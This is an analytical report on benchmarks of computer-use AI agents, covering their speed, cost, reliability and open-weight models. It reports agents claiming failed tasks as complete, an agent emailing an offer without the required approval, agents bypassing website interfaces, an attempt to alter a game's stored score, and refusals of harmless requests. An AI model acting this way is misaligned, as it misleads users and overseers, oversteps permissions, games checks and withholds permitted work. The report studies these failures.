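*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and price by running 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on the same virtual machines. It used 50 OSWorld tasks, chosen to keep agents' scores and ranking close to those on the larger test. The scores include partial credit.

| Agent | Score | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
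| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 61.8% | 74 seconds | about $0.01 |

The students in the original study took a median of 112 seconds per task, so the best agents now work at about the speed of a person who is new to the program. An attempt with Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about 11 cents. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes and cost $7.39 per task at a higher reasoning setting.

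A high price doesn't guarantee a better agent. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% of the tasks at $0.51 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56 each. Less reasoning can also make an agent slower. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium, its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that did not work.

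Much of the cost comes from using the screen. Artificial Analysis also gave models the same office tasks with tools for running code instead of a browser. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra then cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. The top models also scored two to three points higher. When an agent can edit a file directly, clicking through a program to get the same result is slower and more expensive.

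That advantage depends on the software. On 343 OpenComputer tasks that an agent could do either way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds with a command line and 622 seconds with the screen. It completed 67.2% of the tasks with the command line and 73.0% with the screen. On other people's websites, a browser agent will usually have to use the slower screen method.

### Ten tasks in a row

A user who hands over a morning's work needs the agent to complete several tasks. If it completes each task with probability $p$ and its failures are independent, it completes $n$ in a row with probability $p^n$. For ten tasks, this probability is 20% at $p = 0.85$, 35% at 0.90 and 82% at 0.98. To have a 90% chance of completing all ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99% on each.

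In practice, failures aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of single runs and succeeded three times out of three on 61.2% of tasks, compared with the roughly 35% expected if attempts were independent. GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness succeeded ten times out of ten on about 36% of tasks and never on about 22%. If attempts at its single-run rate of 58% had been independent, almost no tasks would have fallen in either group.

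The reason is that the success rate varies from task to task. If task $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of tasks that an agent completes $k$ times in a row is the average of $p_i^k$, which is never smaller than the average rate raised to the power $k$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^k \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\right)^k$$

The two sides are equal only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

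This clustering helps someone who gives the agent the same job every week, because an agent that has produced the sales chart correctly several times will probably do so again. The 20% and 35% figures still apply to someone who picks ten unrelated tasks at random, since each new one may be a task that the agent always fails. If the ten tasks share a file, the odds may be worse, because a value misread in the second task can spoil the next eight.

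Clustered failures also make retries less useful. For four of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 try again up to five times after a failure, its success rate rose only from 70.2% to 73.2%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen above 99%. Feedback about what was wrong raised it to 77.4%, but someone has to know what was wrong to give that feedback.

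An agent's score can therefore be much higher if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds than if every attempt must succeed. In *CoworkerBench*, the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of the workdays on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. Some testers now report the strictest of these figures. In a separate test of analyst work, Artificial Analysis counts a task as solved only if the model answers correctly on all five attempts.

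### Failures that the agent reports as successes

A retry also depends on someone noticing the failure, and agents rarely point it out. In the office study, models finished 400 attempts that lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The instructions told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete, so most of these reports were probably sincere mistakes.

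*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) found the same pattern on OSWorld. Its agent, built on a Qwen model, scored 82.9% with partial credit and completed 290 of the 361 tasks in full. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 runs it failed. Once it had started work on a task, it never used the action for declaring failure, although an earlier stage had correctly refused 20 impossible tasks.

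The agent's final report was almost useless for judging whether it had completed a task, because it completed 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of those it reported as done. Its written reasoning sometimes contained better clues. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" but later reported success. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

Agents falsely report success more often when the software is misleading. In 75% of the six agents' failures on the altered websites, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. When a site falsely indicated success, the agent could have found the problem by reloading the page or rereading the record, but the agents still failed 70% of those runs.

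An unnoticed failure usually costs more than a declared one, because the user acts on the result. If an agent says it couldn't submit an expense claim, the user spends a few minutes submitting it. If it wrongly says that it did, the user may find out after the deadline. Let $q$ be the agent's failure rate, $u$ the share of failures that it reports as successes, $h$ the cost of redoing a task after a declared failure and $L$ the cost of a failure that nobody notices in time. The average cost of failures per task is

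$$q\,[(1-u)\,h + u\,L]$$

Suppose that redoing a task costs $1 and an unnoticed failure costs $50. An agent that fails 15% of its tasks and reports 90% of those failures as successes costs its user an average of $6.77 per task. If it reported every failure correctly, the average would be 15 cents. If it failed only 2% of its tasks but still reported 90% of those failures as successes, the average would be about 90 cents, eight times the price of having Gemini 3.8 Flash do the task.

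The user can avoid most of this by checking every result. If a check always finds the failure, it is worth doing when it costs less than $q\,u\,(L-h)$, which is $6.62 for the agent that fails 15% of the time and 88 cents for the one that fails 2%. The choice can therefore be harder with a better agent, because checking every result may cost more than the rare mistakes it would catch. When a check would save only a few cents on average, as with renaming a folder of holiday photos, an 85% agent may be good enough without any checking.

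Checking afterwards doesn't help when the action has already taken effect. In one workday that Barres and colleagues simulated, an agent at a television station has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one of three runs. In the other two, it emailed the advertiser an offer without approval. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it.

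## Why do the same agents fail at longer work and real transactions?

In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 83% on OSWorld. A month later it completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the typical task takes a person about 48 times as long. Scores also drop when an agent has to repeat a job for many documents, move records between hospital systems, or submit a form on a live website. This is partly because longer work gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Some agents also stop before the last step, and some websites block agents.

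### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in the new benchmark include filling in purchase orders, editing video, applying for a visa and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* paper (2026), 69.6% of them take a skilled person more than an hour. About 65% require at least two programs or web services.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drew on online discussions and their own work for ideas. XLANG Lab also interviewed practitioners, which produced good tasks but took too long to do at scale. The benchmark is therefore closer to professional work than the original OSWorld, but people outside the professions it covers wrote most of its tasks.

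The agent works on a desktop connected to 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. Because the lab controls these sites, it can change a task while the agent is working. In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive partway through and change what the agent should do. Another six test whether the agent asks for help when the evidence is missing or contradictory. The agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that answers only from facts prepared for that task.

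Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of the final state, and a model judge determines about 12% of the score. Before the release, two people worked through every task from start to finish, and XLANG Lab revised or removed tasks that proved unclear. The process therefore suggests that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't provide a human baseline like the students' 72% on OSWorld.

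### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended the AI conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim back the conference fee, flights and accommodation. XLANG Lab describes one run in detail:

1. The agent reads the employer's travel policy and finds the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for air fares.
2. It goes through the receipts in the user's inbox. One, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes. The agent needs the total, $2,353.99.
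3. At step 139 it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which are not in the instruction or the emails.
4. At step 249 it filters the bank account by travel and compares two flight payments and two accommodation payments with the receipts.
5. It writes a short program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim at step 492.

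The expense system accepted the claim and gave it a number, but the agent had got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left out some of the images. The run received a partial score of 76% and counted as a failure in the success rate. A finance department might ask for the missing images or send the claim back. If nobody noticed the wrong location, the user could receive the wrong allowance.

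### What went wrong in the failed runs

With several actions allowed per step, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, both with partial scores of about 49%.

Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks ($34.2/79.4 \approx 43\%$). Most of the lost credit therefore didn't come from near misses like the expense claim.

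Completion fell as tasks got longer. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that a person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, which XLANG Lab defines as an average partial score above 70%.

More steps helped some agents much more than others. On Yutori's leaderboard, raising the budget from 150 to 500 steps increased Opus 4.7's partial score from 20.3% to 49.1%, because Opus took only one action per step in those runs. GPT-5.5, which sends actions in batches, gained less than three points. According to Steel.dev, GPT-5.5's success rate was 13.0% with either budget.

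XLANG Lab examined the runs and found that the agents could usually click, type and write code well enough but had more trouble keeping track of the whole task. Some dropped a requirement in the instruction, such as a file format or a rule for naming files. Others gathered the right details early but had lost them by the time they wrote the final document.

Missed updates caused failures in a purchasing task where the agent fills in an order form using rules that a manager posts in a team chat. While the agent is reading one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 preserved the form's layout but missed a late approval for some Salesforce software. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

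Agents also guessed, or left gaps, when they should have asked. In a task about a US exchange visa, weaker agents submitted applications without the required proof of funds. Opus 4.7 noticed the problem, asked the simulated user, received a corrected certificate for $18,000 and submitted the form. It still lost some credit, which XLANG Lab attributes to a fault in the checker. Scores on this benchmark can therefore also be too low.

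A few tasks need quick reactions. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up offer moves around the screen. A person would close it without much thought, but by the time the agent has looked at a screenshot, found the "close" button and clicked, the button has moved.

Finally, agents spent little effort on repairing mistakes. When XLANG Lab categorised their activity, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for nearly every model. The lab expects large gains from agents that monitor and correct themselves more. That is plausible, but the low share alone doesn't show it, because an agent can't repair an error it hasn't recognised. A separate final check may also miss the error, as with Salesforce's StateAct harness.

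### Results since June 2026

Newer models have done much better, although developers often publish only the partial score. The table combines results listed by Steel.dev with the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark.

| System | Tested by | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not published | 62.6% |
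| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Not listed | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, as listed by Steel.dev | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, on its own leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

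Snorkel AI (2026) dates the launch of Fable 5.1 to the start of September, so the best published success rate roughly doubled in about ten weeks. The exact gain is uncertain because Anthropic notes that it modified tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset that works offline, and Snorkel AI has two quite different results for Opus 5. The higher one, 44.33%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108 but matches 43 out of 97. If that run left out 11 tasks and Opus 5 would have failed them all, its success rate on all 108 would be about 40%.

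The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes fewer tasks. Steel.dev and Yutori rank systems by partial score, whereas Epoch AI charts the success rate. Steel.dev's summary gives 32.0% as the highest success rate, although its own table lists Fable 5.1 at 41.7%.

News reports have confused the two measures. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, calls Sai's 73% a success rate and concludes that about three quarters of tasks could run without human intervention. Sai completed 28% of the tasks, so a person would have had to finish or correct the rest. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra "scored 72.6%" and completed tasks 47% faster than its predecessor, which could lead readers to mistake 72.6% for the share of tasks completed.

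The cost of a completed task has also fallen. An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task counting failed attempts. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt for Sai, or about $56 per completed task. Neither figure includes the time someone needs to check which tasks the agent completed. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and a median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person.

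### Repeating one job many times

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repetitive work is easier for agents, since they have to learn the procedure only once. Its 100 tasks include entering a pile of receipts, marking a class's exams and filling in an insurance claim from several documents. A person needs about 50 to 200 steps for each.

The best agent, GPT-5.4, filled in 68.3% of the fields correctly but completed only 11.5% of the tasks. People got 88.4% of the fields right and completed 82.6% of the tasks. People's errors were therefore concentrated in a few tasks, while the agent made at least one error in nearly every task. Correcting the agent's work takes a lot of effort because someone has to check every form.

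Many failures came from stopping early. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting documents and then started the email to the insurer. It typed the subject in the "To" field, attached nothing and never sent the message. Wu and colleagues also found that an agent may take a notice such as "Invoice submitted successfully" to mean that the whole job is finished. Agents often skipped final steps that the instruction only implied, such as filling in a summary table.

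Giving each receipt to a fresh agent made performance worse when Wu and colleagues tried it with GPT-5 in the Agent S2.5 harness. The share of receipts and similar items processed correctly fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. The agents shared one computer, so each had to work with the mistakes earlier ones had left. In one run, an agent deleted receipts it had wrongly identified as incorrect and couldn't find them again. The next agent was left with a form that had the numbers filled in but no receipt attached, so it uploaded one and reported that it had finished.

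Showing the agent a recorded human example worked better. Wu and colleagues stored the example as a graph of steps and gave the agent only the part relevant to its next action. The share of items processed correctly rose from 25.3% to 41.2%. This suggests the agent failed partly because it didn't know the procedure, which a new employee would also need to be taught.

### Hospital paperwork

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the paperwork that passes between hospitals and insurers. The team watched staff do this work for more than 100 hours, then built copies of a patient records system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The 135 tasks include requesting an insurer's approval for treatment and appealing against a refused claim. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask in it.

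In some tasks, the right decision is to stop. In one, a doctor has ordered a feeding pump, but the patient's required examination was more than six months earlier. The agent should notice the date, leave the order open and write a note asking for a new examination. It fails if it faxes the paperwork to the supplier.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 36.3%, while GPT-5.4 passed the most subtasks, 82.8%. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, was surprised by the "huge gap" between these numbers (Stanford Medicine, 2026). The numbers come from different agents, and much of the gap arises because an agent must pass every subtask to complete a task. A task has 12.6 subtasks on average. If GPT-5.4 passed each one with a probability of 82.8% and its failures were independent, it would complete about $0.828^{12.6} \approx 9\%$ of tasks of that length. It actually completed 26.7%, because its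 failures were clustered in some tasks.

The same model's score varied widely with its harness and what it could observe:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Researchers' harness, screenshots | 14.8% |
| Anthropic's harness, screenshots | 36.3% |
| Researchers' harness, accessibility tree | 51.9% |

Steel.dev highlights the jump from 14.8% to 51.9%. The tree gave every button and field a stable name, so the agent didn't have to locate them on the screen. But Bedi and colleagues point out that real hospital systems rarely provide such clean names, so the result is better evidence of how much of the difficulty came from using the screen than of what a hospital could expect. Even without the tree, Anthropic's harness more than doubled the score, so the researchers' simpler harness also partly explains the 14.8%.

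The remaining failures resemble those in OSWorld 2.0. When agents discovered on an insurer's website that they needed a detail from the patient's record, they rarely went back for it. They also avoided downloading and uploading files, and forgot information they hadn't written down in the notes the harness provided.

Training on similar tasks helped. Bedi and colleagues trained a Qwen 3.5 model on successful runs of 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40%, up from about 17% before training. The best model without this training completed about 26%, a difference of only five tasks. Several of the researchers also work for Kinetic Systems, and the trained model's name includes the company's. Still, the gain from training suggests that unfamiliarity with the work caused some of the failures.

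Good results on copies of medical software may not carry over to the real programs. *MedCUA-Bench* (2026) tested 23 agents that worked only from screenshots. The best agent completed 54.2% of the benchmark's tasks, which mostly use reconstructed clinical software, but every agent scored below 9% on OpenEMR, a real patient records program.

### Submitting forms on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. The agent has to buy something, book an appointment or apply for a job, so it must change something on the site instead of just finding information.

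Testing an agent on live websites would normally place real orders and submit real applications. To prevent this, a person first does the task and identifies the network request that would place the order or send the form. When the agent triggers the same request, software in the browser records its contents and blocks it. The website works normally up to that point. A model judge then compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's version.

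| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks (44.4%), and no task was completed by all eight. Human graders scored Sonnet 4.6's runs at 34.6%, so its low score isn't due to a model judge grading too harshly. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored very differently on these tasks, although they had scored about the same on OSWorld.

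The agents failed for several reasons. Anti-bot systems blocked some agents, which didn't type or move the mouse as a person would. Some models refused harmless requests because of their safety rules. In many runs, six of the eight models reached the final confirmation page but didn't press "submit" or "place order". GPT-5.4 took an average of only 13 actions per task and ended more than half of its runs itself, so its 6.5% score is weak evidence of whether it could have filled in the forms.

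Some runs failed because the agent gave up, and others failed even though it kept trying. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in its successful runs and 120 in its failed ones, where it often retried a blocked page or the final submission. The user had asked for the order, so an agent that always stops before placing it leaves the user to finish the task. Stopping there can still sometimes be sensible, because a wrong purchase is worse than an unfinished one.

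All eight models came out before Opus 4.8 and ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, so the 33.3% describes agents from early 2026. Newer models might do much better. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a payment they couldn't safely block, all of which would come up when someone asks an agent to do their errands.

### Will larger models be enough?

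Steelman Labs, which builds computer-use agents, argued in *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) that current methods won't solve these problems. It called larger models and more tokens "a dead end" for work in graphical interfaces. It says the usual cycle of screenshot, reasoning and action is too slow for a screen that changes, so agents avoid the interface and spend their reasoning on complicated workarounds.

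In an OSWorld 2.0 task that involved booking a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that receives bookings and sent a reservation there directly. In another task, about playing a game, Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score. Steelman Labs proposes using one model to plan the work and a faster one to watch the screen and control the mouse. It sells this idea, so it stands to gain if the usual approach fails.

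The opposite view is that scores on OSWorld 2.0 will approach the maximum, just as they did on OSWorld. On the older test, the odds of success doubled about every 4.9 months. If the odds on OSWorld 2.0 rose at the same pace from a 20.6% success rate in June 2026, the best agents would reach 85% around April 2028. Starting from Fable 5.1's 41.7% in September, they would reach it in late 2027. They could reach it before either date, since progress was faster than this in the first ten weeks.

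The results since July count against the strongest form of Steelman Labs' claim. Steelman Labs cited 20.6% as the best success rate, but newer general models soon reached 30 to 40% or more. The near-perfect scores on Artificial Analysis's office tasks also show that the best models can use an ordinary, slow-moving interface well. Steelman Labs also writes that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but XLANG Lab found that they did so in about a third.

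Its argument about fast-changing screens has held up better. Only six OSWorld 2.0 tasks test them, so an agent could reach 90% without solving any of them. The higher scores also don't show whether newer agents use the interface more or have become better at avoiding it. On a user's own computer, avoiding the interface can be the better method, as it was with StateAct.

That shortcut is less dependable on somebody else's website. The owner can change or close the internal address an agent has found, and may treat a booking that arrives without any clicks as an attack. Training could teach agents to press "submit" when the user has asked them to and to keep better track of long forms. It can't help as much with anti-bot systems, because website owners can strengthen them as agents improve.

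## How close are open-weight agents to the best closed ones?

One open-weight agent scores 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, according to its developer, less than two points below the best closed single model on the official leaderboard. When other researchers ran the same model, it scored 59.2%, about 20 points below Claude Opus 5. The open-weight models tested so far are further behind on work that takes a person an hour or more.

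### OpenCUA and its training data

In October 2025 OpenCUA-72B averaged 45.0% over three runs, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, called the best result of any open-source model. Many of them belong to XLANG Lab, which also maintains OSWorld, so they kept tasks that overlap with the benchmark out of the training data. They released the model along with their code, their recording tool and much of their data, called AgentNet. It shows how people can build such an agent in the open:

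1. **Recording.** Annotators installed a program that recorded their screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked on their own computers. They chose from about 200 applications and websites. AgentNet has 22,625 of these tasks, with an average of 18.6 steps. A little over half come from Windows and the rest from macOS and Ubuntu.
2. **Compression.** One task can produce thousands of small mouse and keyboard events. A program merged them into actions that an agent can take, such as typing a whole word or scrolling down once.
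3. **Matching.** The program paired each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse began to move. A later image would show the pointer already resting on the right button and give away the answer.
4. **Reasoning.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the screens before and after each action and marked the mistakes. For each correct action it wrote out a plan and a reflection on earlier steps. The model then learned to produce both the reasoning and the action.

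The last step made the largest difference. A model trained only on screens and actions scored 4.4% on OSWorld, so much of the open model's ability came from a closed one. The team trained its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on 41,428 recordings. AgentNet is smaller than this full training set because Moonshot AI released only some of the Ubuntu recordings it made.

A year later, researchers reached a similar score with a far smaller model. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 5,000 examples from successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The training used one machine with eight graphics cards and raised the model's score on a copy of OSWorld's desktop from 27.1% to 44.8%. The comparison with OpenCUA-72B is rough, because the test left out the impossible tasks and the training covered the same programs as the test. When an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, supplied the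 examples instead, the score reached only 35.4%, so using the strong closed model's output added about nine points.

### Which high-scoring models can people download?

Alibaba's Qwen team released two models in August 2026 whose scores are easy to confuse. The larger one, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, according to a translation of the release notes in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026). Alibaba (2026) first offered it through its own service and promised to release the weights the following week. The weights are now public under a custom licence, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports, but they omit part of the hosted model. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version accepts only text.

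The text-only version can't read screenshots, so it can't reproduce the 86.1%, and the card lists no OSWorld score for it. It could still work from an accessibility tree or direct a second model that reads images, but either setup would be a different agent and need its own test.

The smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, does read images. Qwen reports that it scores 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified. That score can't be checked against the official leaderboard, because the latest available copy dates from a week before Qwen released the weights on 14 August. LM Studio, whose software runs models on personal computers, says the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially.

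Kimi K3 is much larger. Moonshot AI promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July, and has since released them under its own licence, which allows people to run, fine-tune and modify the model subject to its terms. The download includes the part that reads images, according to the model card. But the official leaderboard had no result for K3 in early August, so its predecessors are easier to compare with closed models.

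Yutori lists three other open-weight models above 70%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and MiniMax M3 scored 75.2%. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from H Company, averaged 80.4% over two runs whose scores differed by three or four points. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 73.3%, but it doesn't count as open-weight because Qwen's list of released weights skips from version 3.6 to 3.8.

### The lag in months

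One way to measure open models' lag is to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. The table compares only single models, since a framework such as Agent S3 may combine several. The closed models' scores come from their developers.

| Open-weight model | Score | Date | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61.4%), September 2025 | Less than a month |
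| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (66.3%), November 2025 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 (75.0%), March 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (83.4%), May 2026 | None: the open model was first |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (75.0%), March 2026 | 3 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.3% | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (85.0%), June 2026 | 2 months |

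In the MiniMax row, 75.0% and 75.2% count as equal because they differ by less than one task. Holo3's lead is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 79.6% before Anthropic fixed its harness and replaced that figure, so a closed model may have reached 80.4% first.

This method can make a lag look too short when a closed model jumps far past the open one. OpenCUA-72B seems to have been only days behind, but Sonnet 4.5 was 16 points ahead of it. The odds of success show the size of such a lead. On OSWorld the best odds doubled about every 4.9 months, so the lead can be converted into time:

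$$\text{lag in months} = 4.9 \times \log_2\left(\frac{o_{\text{closed}}}{o_{\text{open}}}\right)$$

OpenCUA-72B's odds of success were 0.82 and Sonnet 4.5's were 1.59, which gives a lag of 4.7 months. Qwen3.8-27B's odds were 5.4, compared with 6.1 for Fable 5, which scored 86.0% on the official leaderboard. That gives a lag of about one month, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On developers' figures, open models went from almost five months behind to nearly level within a year.

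The lag is longer in the independent runs. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models on OSWorld, each in a fairly plain harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7%, not far below its 83.4% on the official leaderboard, while Qwen3.8-27B fell from its reported 84.3% to 59.2%. By the same formula, Qwen3.8-27B was 6.6 months behind Opus 5.

Differences in the tasks can't explain most of Qwen's drop. The researchers left out 29 impossible tasks, but even if Qwen3.8-27B had passed all of them, its score would have risen only to about 62.5%. They also ran the model with its reasoning switched off, although it is on by default. Switching it on lowered the score to 44.5% and made the runs about half as long.

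The settings may still have lowered the model's score, because Zhou and colleagues always took its most likely next word, whereas Qwen recommends some randomness. They don't claim to reproduce developers' scores, most of which come without a script that others can run. Qwen's notes on its tests don't describe the harness behind the 84.3% either. Someone who downloads the model doesn't necessarily get the set-up that produced that score, so their first results may be closer to 59.2%.

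### Wider gaps on other tests

The gap also depends on the type of task. The last column of this table divides the closed model's odds of success by the open model's, so 1 means the two models have equal odds.

| Test | Tested or reported by | Open-weight model | Closed model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Qwen; official leaderboard | Qwen3.8-27B, 84.3% | Claude Opus 5, 83.4% | 0.9 |
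| WebArena Verified | Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B, 64.8% | Claude Fable 5, 71.3% | 1.3 |
| OSWorld | *CUA-Lite* | Qwen3.8-27B, 59.2% | Claude Opus 5, 78.7% | 2.5 |
| WebArena, one task per template | *CUA-Lite* | Qwen3.8-27B, 24.5% | Claude Opus 5, 51.7% | 3.3 |
| WebVoyager, on copied websites | *CUA-Lite* | Qwen3.8-27B, 55.4% | Claude Opus 5, 90.4% | 7.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | XLANG Lab | Kimi K2.6, 4.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | 5.4 |

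In the *CUA-Lite* runs, the gap was wider on websites than on the desktop. Part of the website gap may be specific to Qwen3.8-27B. UI-Venus-2-9B, an open-weight model with a third as many parameters, scored 72.9% on the copied WebVoyager sites and 30.7% on WebArena.

Qwen3.8-27B located items on a screen about as well as GPT-5.5 but completed fewer tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can point to the right item on a crowded professional screen, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.5%. On OSWorld, GPT-5.5 completed 12 percentage points more of the tasks, so difficulty locating items doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap.

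This weakness matters more on long tasks. Kimi K2.6 completed five of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, while Opus 4.8 completed about 22. Opus could send several actions at once in that run, but when XLANG Lab limited it to one action per step, like Kimi, it still completed about 20 (18.5%). On the original OSWorld, Opus's odds of success were only about 1.8 times Kimi's.

Kimi cost about $6.60 per attempt, compared with $72.40 for Opus. Because Kimi failed so often, the gap per completed task was proportionally smaller, at about $143 for Kimi and $351 for Opus. MiniMax M3, which also completed 4.6% of tasks, cost about $52 per completed task.

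Qwen3.8-Max did far better on OSWorld 2.0, with a reported 19.4%. According to Tabbit's copy of the release notes, this is the share of tasks that received full credit, which equals 21 of 108 tasks and is close to Opus 4.8's result. The notes also list a partial score of 46.7%, which is the figure comparable to Fable 5's 66.1% in the same table. All of these Qwen results belong to the hosted model that reads images, so they don't show that a downloadable agent can do the same.

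The *CUA-Lite* results on OSWorld 2.1 show an even larger gap, with 2.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 63.1% for Opus 5. These scores must include partial credit, because neither matches a whole number of the 99 tasks used. A partial score of 2.4% means the agent made almost no progress on most tasks. Kimi K2.6 had a partial score of 22.1% on the earlier version, so the plain harness may have suited Qwen3.8-27B badly. Even so, no open-weight model in these runs scored above 3.2%.

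### What running one takes

A model is only widely available if people can run it, and memory is the first obstacle. A model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bits each, needs $N \times b/8$ bytes of memory. For home use, people often compress models to four bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Graphics cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One consumer card with 24 GB |
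| Holo3-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One consumer card with 24 GB |
| OpenCUA-72B | 72 billion | 36 GB | Two consumer cards with 24 GB |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 214 GB | Three data-centre cards with 80 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen data-centre cards with 80 GB |

These are minimums, because the agent also needs memory for screenshots and the text it has written so far. A gaming computer can hold one of the two smallest models, but Kimi K3 needs a cluster of servers or one exceptionally large server.

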